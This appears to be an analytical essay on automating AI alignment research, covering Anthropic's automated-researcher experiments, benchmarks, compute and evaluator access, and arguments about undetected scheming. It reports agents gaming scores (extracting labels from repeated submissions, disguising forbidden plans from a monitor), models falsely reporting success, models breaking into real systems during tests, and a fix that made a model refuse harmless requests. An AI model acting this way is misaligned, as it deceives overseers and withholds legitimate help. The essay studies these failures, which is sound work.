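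The agents also cheated. On mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, and told the student to choose it without consulting the teacher. On code, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge. Agents could submit predictions to the scoring server without limit, so some changed one prediction at a time and learned the correct label from the change in the score. The researchers disqualified the cheating they found, but had not predicted these tricks. Unlimited submissions also let honest agents tune their methods to the test, so the results on mathematics and code are a better guide than the 0.97.

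People gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or giving some training examples more weight. Without these suggestions, nine agents soon converged on a few ideas and scored below 0.7. Agents did worse with more detailed guidance such as a fixed workflow, and much worse with a list of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance. Many of those ideas sounded sensible but failed in practice.

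Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, called proposing research directions the only meaningful role that people had in the study. But people also chose a problem with a clear score, removed obvious shortcuts from the data and caught the agents that found other shortcuts.

### Ten known failures

In August, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) described a larger experiment. A later version has a more cautious title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, which fits the results better.

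The ten failures were sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), jailbreaks, prompt injection, power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violation, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty. In a prompt injection, a model obeys an instruction hidden in the material it is reading. Reward hacking is exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored. For each failure, the researchers picked a small open model that had plenty of room to improve, and the agents tried to fix it in a repeated loop:

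1. Before the loop starts, four agents survey the published research.
2. Five AARs based on Claude Opus 4.8 work in parallel. Each reads the survey and a shared leaderboard, then chooses a method.
3. The AAR writes a short paper about its method before it has any results, so it can't change its reasons afterwards.
4. A monitoring model reads the code and rejects any method that uses test data or text from a stronger model.
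5. The AAR trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one processor.
6. A separate program scores the trained model, and the AAR posts the result for the others to build on.

The loop ran for up to 48 hours, or until the scores stopped rising. Agents submitted a trained model instead of a list of predictions, which also prevented them from extracting the correct labels one at a time, as agents had done in April.

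Each failure had three to five benchmarks. A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares. For example, a method that closes 90%, 90% and 10% of three gaps has an ordinary average of 63% but a geometric mean of 43%. A method that closes 60% of each gap scores 60%, so an agent scores higher by improving on all the benchmarks than by excelling at two. If a model shows no improvement on at least one benchmark, its overall score is zero.

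The agents closed between 26% (sycophancy) and 96% (reward hacking) of the gap. On all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods worked on models up to 4.7 times as large and did well under Petri, an automated auditing tool of the kind Leike describes.

Using several benchmarks was essential. When agents worked on a single prompt-injection benchmark, their method closed 71% of its gap, but it closed only 2% of the gap on one related benchmark and made the gap on another 12% larger. Even with several benchmarks, a higher score didn't always mean a safer model. On Petri's ten-point scale for deception, where lower is safer, the untrained model scored 7.5. A method from the middle of the leaderboard lowered this to 5.4 and the winning method lowered it to 5.7, though the difference between the two methods could be due to chance.

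The fixes also made all ten models worse at following precise instructions, with scores on five of them falling by 9.5 to 12 percentage points. The check allowed these drops because its samples were small, so a method failed only if a score dropped by more than roughly 11 to 13 points. Anthropic states in its web summary that the fixes did not degrade the models' capabilities, but the paper's wording, "largely preserving", is more accurate.

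Chen and colleagues also ran 12 agents for a week on a model with 32 billion parameters, using a single score that covered ten kinds of harm. The highest score was 48, but the model that achieved it refused too many harmless requests. The best acceptable model scored 21.6. If the researchers had not planned beforehand to measure excessive refusals, the agents' winning model would have been much less helpful.

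### Agents against 28 researchers

For seven of the failures, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked in technical AI safety for an average of two and a half years. Each person had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures and had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The team then implemented the ideas and scored them the same way as the agents' methods.

The agents beat the best human idea on all seven failures, taking 6.4 hours on average. The human ideas were easier to beat on three of the seven, because none of them both passed the capability check and scored above zero. On the other four, the agents took an average of 8.6 hours.

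The people were at a large disadvantage because they could not test and revise their ideas. The agents tried about 150 methods per failure and kept the best, while people proposed about four. More attempts are a real advantage, but they also inflate the winning score. If every method were equally good and the scores had a random error of about three points, the best of 150 would look about eight points better than it was, and the best of four about three.

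Anthropic's chart for deception exaggerates the difference further because it compares Claude's best methods, at 85%, with the average human proposal, at 20%. According to the same summary, Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human one. Both methods centred on training the model to answer under pressure as it would answer a plain question. The agents then added pairs of examples that differed only in whether they contained a true or a false statement, so that the model would learn to correct falsehoods without contradicting everything. A researcher who could run experiments might have found that improvement too.

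Chen and colleagues also gave agents a human idea as a starting point in 30 runs, and the results were about the same as in 30 runs where the agents chose their own direction. Giving five agents five different human ideas did not help either, because within about 20 attempts the agents were exploring no more widely than teams that had started from one idea.

The agents still relied on human ideas. Every run began with a survey of research by people, and 98% of the methods for sycophancy used one published technique. The experiment tested only whether one more human idea helped agents that could already read the literature. For sycophancy and power seeking, AI judges rated the human ideas as slightly less novel than the agents' winning methods, so the survey may already have covered most of what those ideas offered.

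A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance. In other cases, agents imitated the format of a benchmark in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan from the reviewer. The monitor detected no cheating in the winning methods. But the true rate may be higher, because the monitor relied partly on agents revealing their intentions in their written reasoning, though these agents were not trying hard to hide them.

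### What an agent-hour costs

An AAR in the August experiment cost about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour that Anthropic paid the human researchers. The $4 covers only running Claude. The April figure of $22 an hour also includes the computing power used to train and test models, so comparing the two figures does not show that agents became cheaper between the experiments.

At $4 an hour compared with $150, an agent is almost 38 times cheaper per hour than a person, but the agents worked for many more hours. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960. People who spent the full eight hours on each of 30 ideas would have cost $36,000, or about $5,100 per failure. On those figures the agents were about five times cheaper, excluding the cost of the processors that trained up to 150 models. Neither total includes the work of choosing the benchmarks and building the system that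 scored the attempts.

### Training a stronger model

In the main experiments, a strong model improved much weaker ones. Laboratories eventually want their models to align more capable successors. Chen and colleagues tried a modest version of this by asking Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which scores slightly higher on a general index of AI ability. The early version had received some initial alignment training but lacked most of what Anthropic normally gives a model.

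In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on a Petri audit covering the ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, with Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%.

The winning set had only about 2,400 examples. The developers of two open models, Tülu 3 and Llama 2-Chat, used about 300,000 and more than 1.4 million comparisons between answers. Anthropic's web summary puts the number of examples at just over 2,000 and calls the method roughly 15,000 times as efficient as the company's own. That efficiency comparison is misleading because Anthropic's training has to prevent many problems beyond the ten in the test. Sonnet 5 also chose its data by testing it with the same kind of audit that produced the final score. The small number of examples is still impressive, but nobody has checked whether the improvement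 lasts through further training on other tasks.

### Research without a score

Agents did much worse when they had to decide for themselves what would answer a question. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about the personalities that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that analyses tables is given data unlike its training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running Claude, and separate credits for processors. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results as if they were submissions to a leading conference.

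The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Their first hypotheses resembled those of the human researchers, who also found a few of the minor results interesting. But the experts gave the two papers scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents' main mistake was to give up good ideas on poor evidence. The one studying personalities had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried six ways to detect unfamiliar data, mostly with artificial examples. When these methods failed, it argued that no such method could exist. One of the experts called this "a huge leap", since the failure of a few methods is weak evidence against all the others.

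AI reviewers pointed out many of the same weaknesses while the agents were still working. In response, the agents qualified and narrowed their claims, but neither started again with a better plan. They finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent, so a larger budget would probably not have helped. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol. This model used better data and spent all the money in just over two days, but again ran experiments too small to support its conclusions.

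Two projects are a small sample, and both models are now several releases old. The design required each agent to produce a paper, which may have encouraged it to write up a failure. The experts knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Some members of the team were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, and they say so. But the AI reviewers' criticisms agreed closely with the experts', so simple prejudice is unlikely to explain the low grades.

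### Can many attempts replace research taste?

Researchers usually say that AI agents doing alignment research lack research taste. Anthropic argues that many cheap attempts might make up for this. Wen and colleagues go further and suggest that if people judge taste only by results, a field may need only a varied set of ideas.

The argument depends on how much processor time each attempt takes. The table gives the number of independent attempts needed for a 90% chance that at least one works, and the processor time those attempts take for a small and a large experiment.

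| Chance that an idea works | Attempts needed | At half an hour each | At 1,000 hours each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 11 | 5.5 hours | 11,000 hours |
| 1 in 50 | 114 | 57 hours | 114,000 hours |
| 1 in 500 | 1,151 | 576 hours | 1,151,000 hours |

Someone with excellent research taste might have ideas that work one time in five. For experiments as small as those in August, an agent whose ideas work one time in 50 can make up the difference cheaply, with about 52 extra hours on one processor. For the large experiments, it would need 103,000 extra hours, so it would be worth paying for someone with good taste.

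The table also applies only if attempts are independent and a reliable score identifies the successes. Agents that all try similar ideas make fewer independent attempts than it seems, as happened in April when they did not have separate starting points. In August, however, teams that explored more widely did not get better scores, perhaps because the published methods were already good enough to build on. In the two open-ended projects, the agents could have made many more attempts but stopped because they misjudged what their results showed. More attempts of the same kind would not have corrected that error.

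Agents may soon have good taste, at least in designing experiments. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested this separately from programming by having the same coding agent run the experiments that people and models proposed. They gave models and 24 experts eight problems, including one about protecting a model from adversarial prompts. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best expert's results with less than half the computing time, at about a thirtieth of the cost. Its estimated advantage was 2.3-fold, with a range from 1.15 to 4.37. These problems came with a score and quick feedback, so the result does not contradict the poor grades in the open-ended projects.

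When agents choose the experiments themselves, the results are mixed. Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, asked six models to propose small experiments based on seven recent papers, then had other agents attempt all 415 proposals. AI judges considered 194 of them sound, valuable and new, and 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way. But the proposing agents were poor at picking their best idea. Their favourites were better than a random choice, but not measurably better than the first idea they wrote down. This matters much more to a laboratory that can run only one proposal than to one that can run them all.

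*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 AI proposals with the papers that researchers went on to publish. The models were fairly good at finding the directions researchers would pursue, but worse at turning them into concrete approaches. This measure favours human habits, because a good idea that nobody published counts against the model. The result is still consistent with the open-ended projects, where the agents began with sensible hypotheses and then tested them badly.

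### What this means for researchers' time

Wen and colleagues say that alignment research has far more promising directions than people to work on them. The two Anthropic experiments are strong evidence that agents can relieve this shortage in directions where results can be scored reliably. Suppose a ten-person team has six people on open-ended research and four on problems that can be scored this way. If agents can take over the scored problems with one person building the tests and watching for cheating, the other three can join the open-ended research, which then has nine people instead of six.

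Researchers' ideas would still matter, because someone has to decide what the agents should try to achieve. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked an agent based on Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 to design difficult tests for other research agents. Claude Opus 5 scored 98 out of 100 on the test the agent designed without help, so it was far too easy. When a person specified the subject in one sentence, a test of whether authors had answered their reviewers' criticisms, Claude scored 83. With detailed instructions and a selection of sources, the score fell to 66. On another subject, detailed guidance lowered Claude's score only from 91 to 84. Each test had just ten tasks and stronger models may need less help, but in these trials a brief statement of the goal was much less useful than detailed guidance from a person who had worked out how to measure it.

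## Computing power, model access and tests as limits

The agents in Anthropic's experiments had computing power, models whose weights they could change, and tests that scored every attempt. Few safety researchers have all three. A university group may have good ideas but little computing power, and an outside tester may get only a few days with a new model. A researcher inside an AI company may have computing power and model access but no test that measures deception.

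### Computing power

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. At that rate, the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026 would last about nine days. Some of Anthropic's spending goes towards serving customers, but no charity could match the rest.

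AI companies use most of their research computing for experiments. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only about 10% of this paid for the final training of released models.

In December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published measurements of the company's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Kaplan considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning use so much of it. He holds this view even though he attributes most of the recent growth in AI abilities to better algorithms and thinks a company might stay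 at the frontier without any single training run above 10^26 operations.

Safety research needs less computing power if small models can stand in for large ones. Kaplan's data give some reason for caution. Four Claude models went through the later stages of training together, and an automated audit then scored their misbehaviour (lower is better). The scores fell steadily from 3.19 for the smallest model, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. A group that could study only the smallest model would therefore see somewhat more misbehaviour than a group studying the largest. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was the most likely to recognise that it was being tested.

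Testing takes computing power too. Most tests of AI agents limit how much computing power an agent may use. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit changes how able the agents appear and how fast they seem to be improving. A tester with little computing power may therefore conclude that a model can't do something dangerous when it could with a higher limit.

Measuring rare behaviour takes especially large numbers of test conversations. If a model takes a harmful action in 2% of test conversations and a fix reduces this to 1%, researchers need about 2,300 conversations with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement by the usual statistical standard. If the fix reduces the rate from 0.02% to 0.01%, they need about 235,000 per version.

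### Can labour replace computing power?

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tried to measure how easily researchers and computing power can replace each other (σ in the production function). It studied OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, so its results are about capabilities research. It reached two very different answers from the same data.

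The first estimate is based on prices. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and companies bought far more of it per researcher. This gives a σ of 2.58, which means when wages double relative to the price of computing, a company uses about six times as much computing per researcher. On this estimate, labour and computing power can easily replace each other.

The second estimate counts experiments instead of operations. It assumes that a company has to test ideas on models close in size to its largest ones, or at some fixed fraction of that size. If the price of an operation halves while the largest model needs ten times as many operations, an experiment costs five times as much. The price of experiments did rise faster than wages, and companies still spent a growing share of their money on them, which people usually do only when they have no good substitute. The resulting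 estimate of σ is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that researchers and large experiments cannot replace each other at all.

Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, one per company per year, and no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing used for training. The second equation therefore has almost the same quantity on both sides, and its very close fit to the data is partly automatic. Denain and Wu's later figures for OpenAI suggest that research used about nine times as much computing as final training runs, although the two papers may draw the line between research and training differently. A wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio stayed constant, but could make both estimates wrong if the true ratio changed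 over the years.

The first estimate also depends on the data. It falls to 1.49 for the years from 2020, and to 0.89 with a different calculation of computing prices. If σ is below 1, adding labour alone eventually produces very little further progress.

AI agents complicate the question of whether labour can replace computing power, because their labour uses computing power too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the computing power that runs AI researchers and the computing power their experiments use as separate possible bottlenecks. A laboratory that splits 1,000 processors equally between agents and experiments would have to give up all its experiments to double the number of agents.

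Growth in computing power can also make AI labour look more productive than it is. METR attributed about 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) replies that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more processors for them. In one of Tadepalli's models, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing^0.45, so doubling labour alone makes progress about 1.46 times as fast, while doubling both makes it twice as fast. After accounting for the extra processors, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below half. You's figures show Anthropic's total computing bill growing fourfold a year, which is consistent with this argument but doesn't show how much of the increase went to research.

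### More processors for the same agent

More computing power helps only if somebody has a good experiment to run on it. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three coding agents write 117 computer science papers from only a topic. They then repeated part of the experiment with Codex, running GPT-5.4, which wrote three new papers on each of eight topics using eight H100 processors instead of one older, slower A6000. Three AI reviewers with access to the code as well as the paper scored the results out of 10.

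The average score fell from 4.51 to 4.26. Scores rose on three topics, including interpretability (by 0.11), stayed the same on one and fell on four. The drop is probably due to chance, but one would expect the average to have risen if processors had been the main limit. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the limit was the agent's ability to design experiments.

That conclusion is convincing for Codex but may not apply to other agents. Codex, the most cautious of the three, planned an average of 5.7 experiments per paper, compared with 10.6 for Claude Code, and often presented its work as a small pilot study. An agent that plans to test one model on one small dataset has little use for eight fast processors. A more ambitious or newer agent might have used them better.

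This result is compatible with Kaplan's view. Anthropic has many experiments worth running, so processors are valuable to it, while Codex ran out of good plans before it ran out of computing power. A funder deciding whether to buy computing power for a safety group could ask which experiments the group has designed but had to postpone or shrink.

### Testers who cannot keep up

Outside testers often have the staff and the methods but too little time with the model. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some of them now get days instead of weeks to test a model before its release. Several testers often share one connection to the model, with a cap on usage.

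Hiring more people wouldn't speed up a test limited by access to the model. Suppose a team wants a model to try 1,000 tasks ten times each, and the team's share of the connection allows 50 attempts an hour. The test would take 200 hours, or more than eight days. In five days, the team would complete only 60% of the attempts.

Good test material can be expensive as well. A client asked Chris Canal's testing company, EquiStamp, for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished vulnerabilities. Canal told Axios that the responsible way to build it was to buy such vulnerabilities, at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid. Twenty would cost $1 million to $2 million. Testers might now find their own with AI, but a flaw soon stops being secret if they report it and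 the software's maintainers patch it.

Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, attributes these problems to companies giving access voluntarily, so testers have to "stay on their good side". Testers may also depend on the companies for computing power. According to its website, METR has received model access and tokens (free use of the models) from AI companies, and uses them for its evaluations, research and engineering.

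More testing days before release would not prevent harm that happens during development. A week before the Axios article, OpenAI's models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face by themselves during safety testing. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues that a capable misaligned model could do harm during training or internal tests. To catch that, testers need access while a company is still developing the model.

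### Evaluators inside the companies

The two leading companies began to offer such access in the autumn. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that the team's six members have company equipment, desks and internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish but can require them to remove some sensitive information.

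OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers assessments by Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for publication delays.

These arrangements help the chosen evaluators much more than the rest of the field. When METR published its assessment of Anthropic's research pace in November, Anthropic said its many redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence, and included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. But other researchers can't reanalyse the redacted evidence, which matters because METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

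An evaluator with access to a model must still work out what to measure. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said in response to Anthropic's announcement that evaluators also need expertise and repeatable tests.

### A score has to come first

A research agent that works by trial and error needs a test before it can begin, because without a score it has no way to choose among the versions of a model it produces. In the August study, people had already built the benchmarks and chosen which ones to combine.

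An exact score can still measure the wrong thing. Last November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies limit the pace of AI development partly by pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan objects that this measure leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes later. GPT-4.5 had a lower (better) loss than o3, at 0.876 compared with 0.902, but o3 scored 149 on Anthropic's index of general ability and GPT-4.5 scored 137. A limit set between the two losses would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model.

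Zhang and colleagues found a similar weakness in an automated reviewer that reads only a paper's text. It gave an average of 5.59 to papers that a leading conference had accepted and 5.34 to papers that the conference had rejected. That gap is 0.25 points, compared with 1.52 for human reviewers scoring the same papers. The automated reviewer also rated Claude Code's papers about as highly as typical human submissions. An agent that optimised for this reviewer's scores would learn little about doing better research.

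Building a good test takes both knowledge and labour. To measure whether a medical chatbot gives in to patients' mistaken beliefs, somebody first has to decide what counts as giving in, since a chatbot should sometimes respect a patient's wishes. Doctors then have to write the cases and agree on the right answers. At half an hour each, 500 cases take 250 hours. Finally, researchers have to check that chatbots with good scores also behave well with real patients. More doctors would finish the cases sooner, but more case writers can't supply the agreed definition of deception that the field still lacks.

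Tests also become less useful over time. Amin Karbasi, Cisco's chief AI scientist, told Axios that there is "a crisis in benchmarking". If every model scores 95%, the test no longer distinguishes between them, and companies may have trained their models on it. Suppose a field has 60 useful tests and loses 20 a year. It has to build 20 a year to keep 60. If models improve twice as fast and it loses 40 a year, it has to do twice as much work to keep the same number.

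### Are tools just stored labour and knowledge?

A benchmark is largely a product of labour and knowledge. Once doctors have written 500 test cases, for example, thousands of researchers and agents can use them at little extra cost. A shortage of benchmarks is therefore a shortage of people to write them or of knowledge about what they should measure. A funder should find out which before paying for more benchmarks.

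It still makes sense to count benchmarks as tools when planning the next few months. A team that needs a test now can't use one that will take a year to build, even if money and people are available. Over several years the distinction matters less, and AI agents may shorten the wait by writing many of the test cases.

Processors also depend on other people's labour and knowledge, but safety researchers can't make them by working longer. They can only buy them or persuade somebody to share them. As agents take over more of the research, a field that was short of people may become short of processors to run the agents on.

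Once a company has built a model, copying the weights costs very little, but outsiders lack access because the company has commercial secrets to protect or fears that somebody will steal or misuse the model. A rule that gave approved testers three weeks with every new model would relieve their shortage of time without adding researchers, ideas or processors to the field.

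## When checking results becomes the limit

Testers would get more results if they had more time with a model, but somebody would still have to interpret the results. Cheap research agents add to that work by producing more results for people to check.

Good judgement therefore seems to become scarce when research labour is plentiful. This scarcity is a labour constraint if the field has too few competent reviewers, and a knowledge constraint if even competent reviewers can't tell good results from bad ones.

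### Too few reviewers, or no way to judge?

Suppose each reviewer of a study independently misses 40% of its errors. Three reviewers together miss about 6%, and five miss about 1%. Now suppose that nobody can recognise a fifth of the errors, and that each reviewer independently misses a quarter of the rest. One reviewer still misses 40%, but five together now miss about 20%. Using fifty reviewers would barely lower that figure, because almost all the errors that five reviewers miss are ones nobody can recognise.

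More reviewing would catch many of the errors that research agents make. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that automate parts of research. Developers had released the code for 83% of them, but only 38% came with the random seeds or logs that a reviewer needs to reproduce a run. Releasing these takes little work and would let reviewers with enough time repeat the experiments.

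Agents can also do some of the checking. In July 2026, Anthropic used an agent to search about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems over the internet, and found three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search had missed a set of transcripts. Staff noticed them in August while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million flagged transcripts and found no other incident as serious. A person spending one minute on each flagged transcript would have needed about 85 working years.

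That search worked because people knew what they were looking for. They had more trouble explaining an incident at UK AISI. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of a cybersecurity test in nine of 43 runs. Newer models behaved better, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether this was because they were better trained or because they knew they were being tested. Having ten times as many people read the transcripts might not settle this, because a model that suspects a test can act the same way as a well-behaved one.

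### The argument from undetected errors

Bowkis and colleagues think that errors nobody recognises could defeat the plan to automate alignment research. In that plan, each generation of agents helps to study the next, and people hand over more of the work each time. The research has to produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates how likely it is that the new agent is scheming, meaning that it covertly pursues a hidden aim. Bowkis and colleagues assume that the agents doing the research are not scheming themselves. Their argument has four premises:

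1. A safety assessment depends on fuzzy tasks that people judge badly, such as deciding what a test of honesty implies about a much more capable model.
2. Agents trained on people's judgements will therefore make errors that their reviewers also miss.
3. These errors will be harder to find than those in research by people.
4. Researchers cannot safely find the errors by trial, because a mistaken assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous system.

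They conclude that agents must do these tasks reliably the first time, and that nobody yet knows how to train them to.

The history of science supports the first premise. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, although they had no good evidence for it. They changed their minds only after the Michelson–Morley experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Physicists were able to correct the mistake because they could keep testing the idea, and nobody was in danger while they were wrong.

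Bowkis and colleagues support the second premise with tests on impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. These results show that agents produce misleading work, but they are weaker evidence that reviewers will miss it, since somebody caught these cases. Both models are also several releases old.

The main reason for the third premise is that training rewards agents for work that people approve of. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors, of which 80 are obvious and 20 are subtle. Training on reviewers' approval might remove 76 of the obvious errors and two of the subtle ones. The agent's work would be much better, with 22 errors left, but 18 of those would be subtle. A reviewer who finds almost nothing wrong may trust the work too much.

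Agents also make mistakes that people would not think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under study that it is being tested. Agents can also produce more research than anyone has time to read carefully, and may one day use arguments that people cannot follow. Unusual mistakes matter less if people and AI reviewers check the same work, because each may catch what the other overlooks. In the two open-ended projects that Kirgis and colleagues ran, AI reviewers noticed many of the weaknesses that the experts later criticised.

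The fourth premise is the most important, because in most fields the first three would only slow progress down. It applies to some failures more than others. The four incidents Anthropic found were serious, but the company could investigate them and notify everyone affected. Bowkis and colleagues accept that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, partly because the models write down what they intend to do. They worry about later systems that could do irreversible harm before anyone noticed. The risk also accumulates over generations. If each generation's assessment has a 3% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous agent, the chance of at least one such mistake in ten generations is about 26%, assuming the mistakes are independent.

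### Ten studies with one assumption

A safety assessment can be wrong even if every study behind it was done correctly. Suppose researchers initially give a new agent a 50% chance of scheming, then run ten studies. An agent that isn't scheming passes every study, while a scheming one has a 50% chance of passing each. The new agent passes all ten. If the studies are independent, a scheming agent had a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing them all, so the probability that the new agent is scheming falls to about 0.1%.

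Now suppose all ten studies depend on the agent being unable to tell when it is being tested. If it can tell, a scheming agent will behave well and pass them all. The table shows the probability that an agent is scheming, given that it has passed all ten.

| Evidence | Probability that the agent is scheming |
|---|---|
| Ten independent studies | 0.1% |
| Ten studies whose shared assumption has a 10% chance of being false | 9.2% |
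| Twenty studies of that kind | 9.1% |
| Ten studies of that kind and one that doesn't need the assumption | 4.8% |
| Ten studies whose shared assumption is certainly false | 50% |

If there is a 10% chance that the assumption is wrong, scheming is about 90 times as likely as the ten studies seemed to show. Ten more studies of the same kind barely change this probability, while a single study that avoids the assumption almost halves it. Agents that can run a thousand studies in a week therefore add little if all the studies rely on the same assumption.

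Researchers can allow for a shared assumption if they know about it. Bowkis and colleagues mention Bayesian belief networks, which safety engineers use to map how pieces of evidence depend on one another, but researchers cannot map an assumption that nobody has noticed. Agents with the same weights and training may share many such assumptions, and so may human reviewers who learned the same methods.

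### METR's review of a real assessment

Anthropic has to combine evidence in this way when it assesses its own models. One claim in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is that its models are "very unlikely" to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has discovered. It rests on four weaker claims:

- Experience with earlier Anthropic models suggests that such misalignment is unlikely.
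- Experience with training processes designed to be adversarial suggests that it is somewhat unlikely.
- The processes used to train these particular models are somewhat unlikely to have produced it.
- The alignment assessment of these models suggests that it is unlikely.

Four moderately reassuring claims can justify a strong conclusion only if they are at least partly independent. If the audits of the earlier models had the same blind spot as the audits of the new ones, the first and last claims would fail together. One possible blind spot, which Anthropic lists among the report's limitations, is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. The report also includes a review by Claude, which may share some of the blind spots of the models it judges.

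In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought Anthropic was probably right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low. Their main reason was that the models were not yet capable enough to cause it, and they put less weight on the company's safeguards and alignment training. They thought the report fell well short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they were not sure Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

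Two groups of experts therefore reached the same conclusion for different reasons. An argument that a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe has to be made again for each stronger model, and at some point it will fail. Evidence that Anthropic's training reliably produces well-behaved models would stay valid for longer. METR had already relied on the models' limited capabilities in 2025, when it reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

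Lack of access explains some of METR's doubts. Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight, and they had only Anthropic's internal version of the report to work from. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but did neither.

METR then had much better access for a second review. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In the accompanying assessment of Anthropic's research pace, METR states that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to combine the evidence. They had more evidence because of the extra access and working hours, but they had not agreed on how to weigh it.

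### Measuring, training and splitting

One reply to Bowkis and colleagues is to give agents only problems that people can measure, as Anthropic did with its ten alignment failures. This is a good use of agents, but people still have to decide what the measurements mean. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* warns that the agents' fixes may damage abilities that nobody measured. Using several kinds of measurement is safer than using one. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) covers fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits, and explains where each falls short. Somebody still has to combine the results, and the three methods may share an assumption.

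Mathematics allows stricter measurement. Halberstadt (2026), in *Why I support prosaic alignment*, writes that AI proved the Riemann hypothesis with only today's practical alignment methods. He wants researchers to break alignment into concrete mathematical questions that future models could answer.

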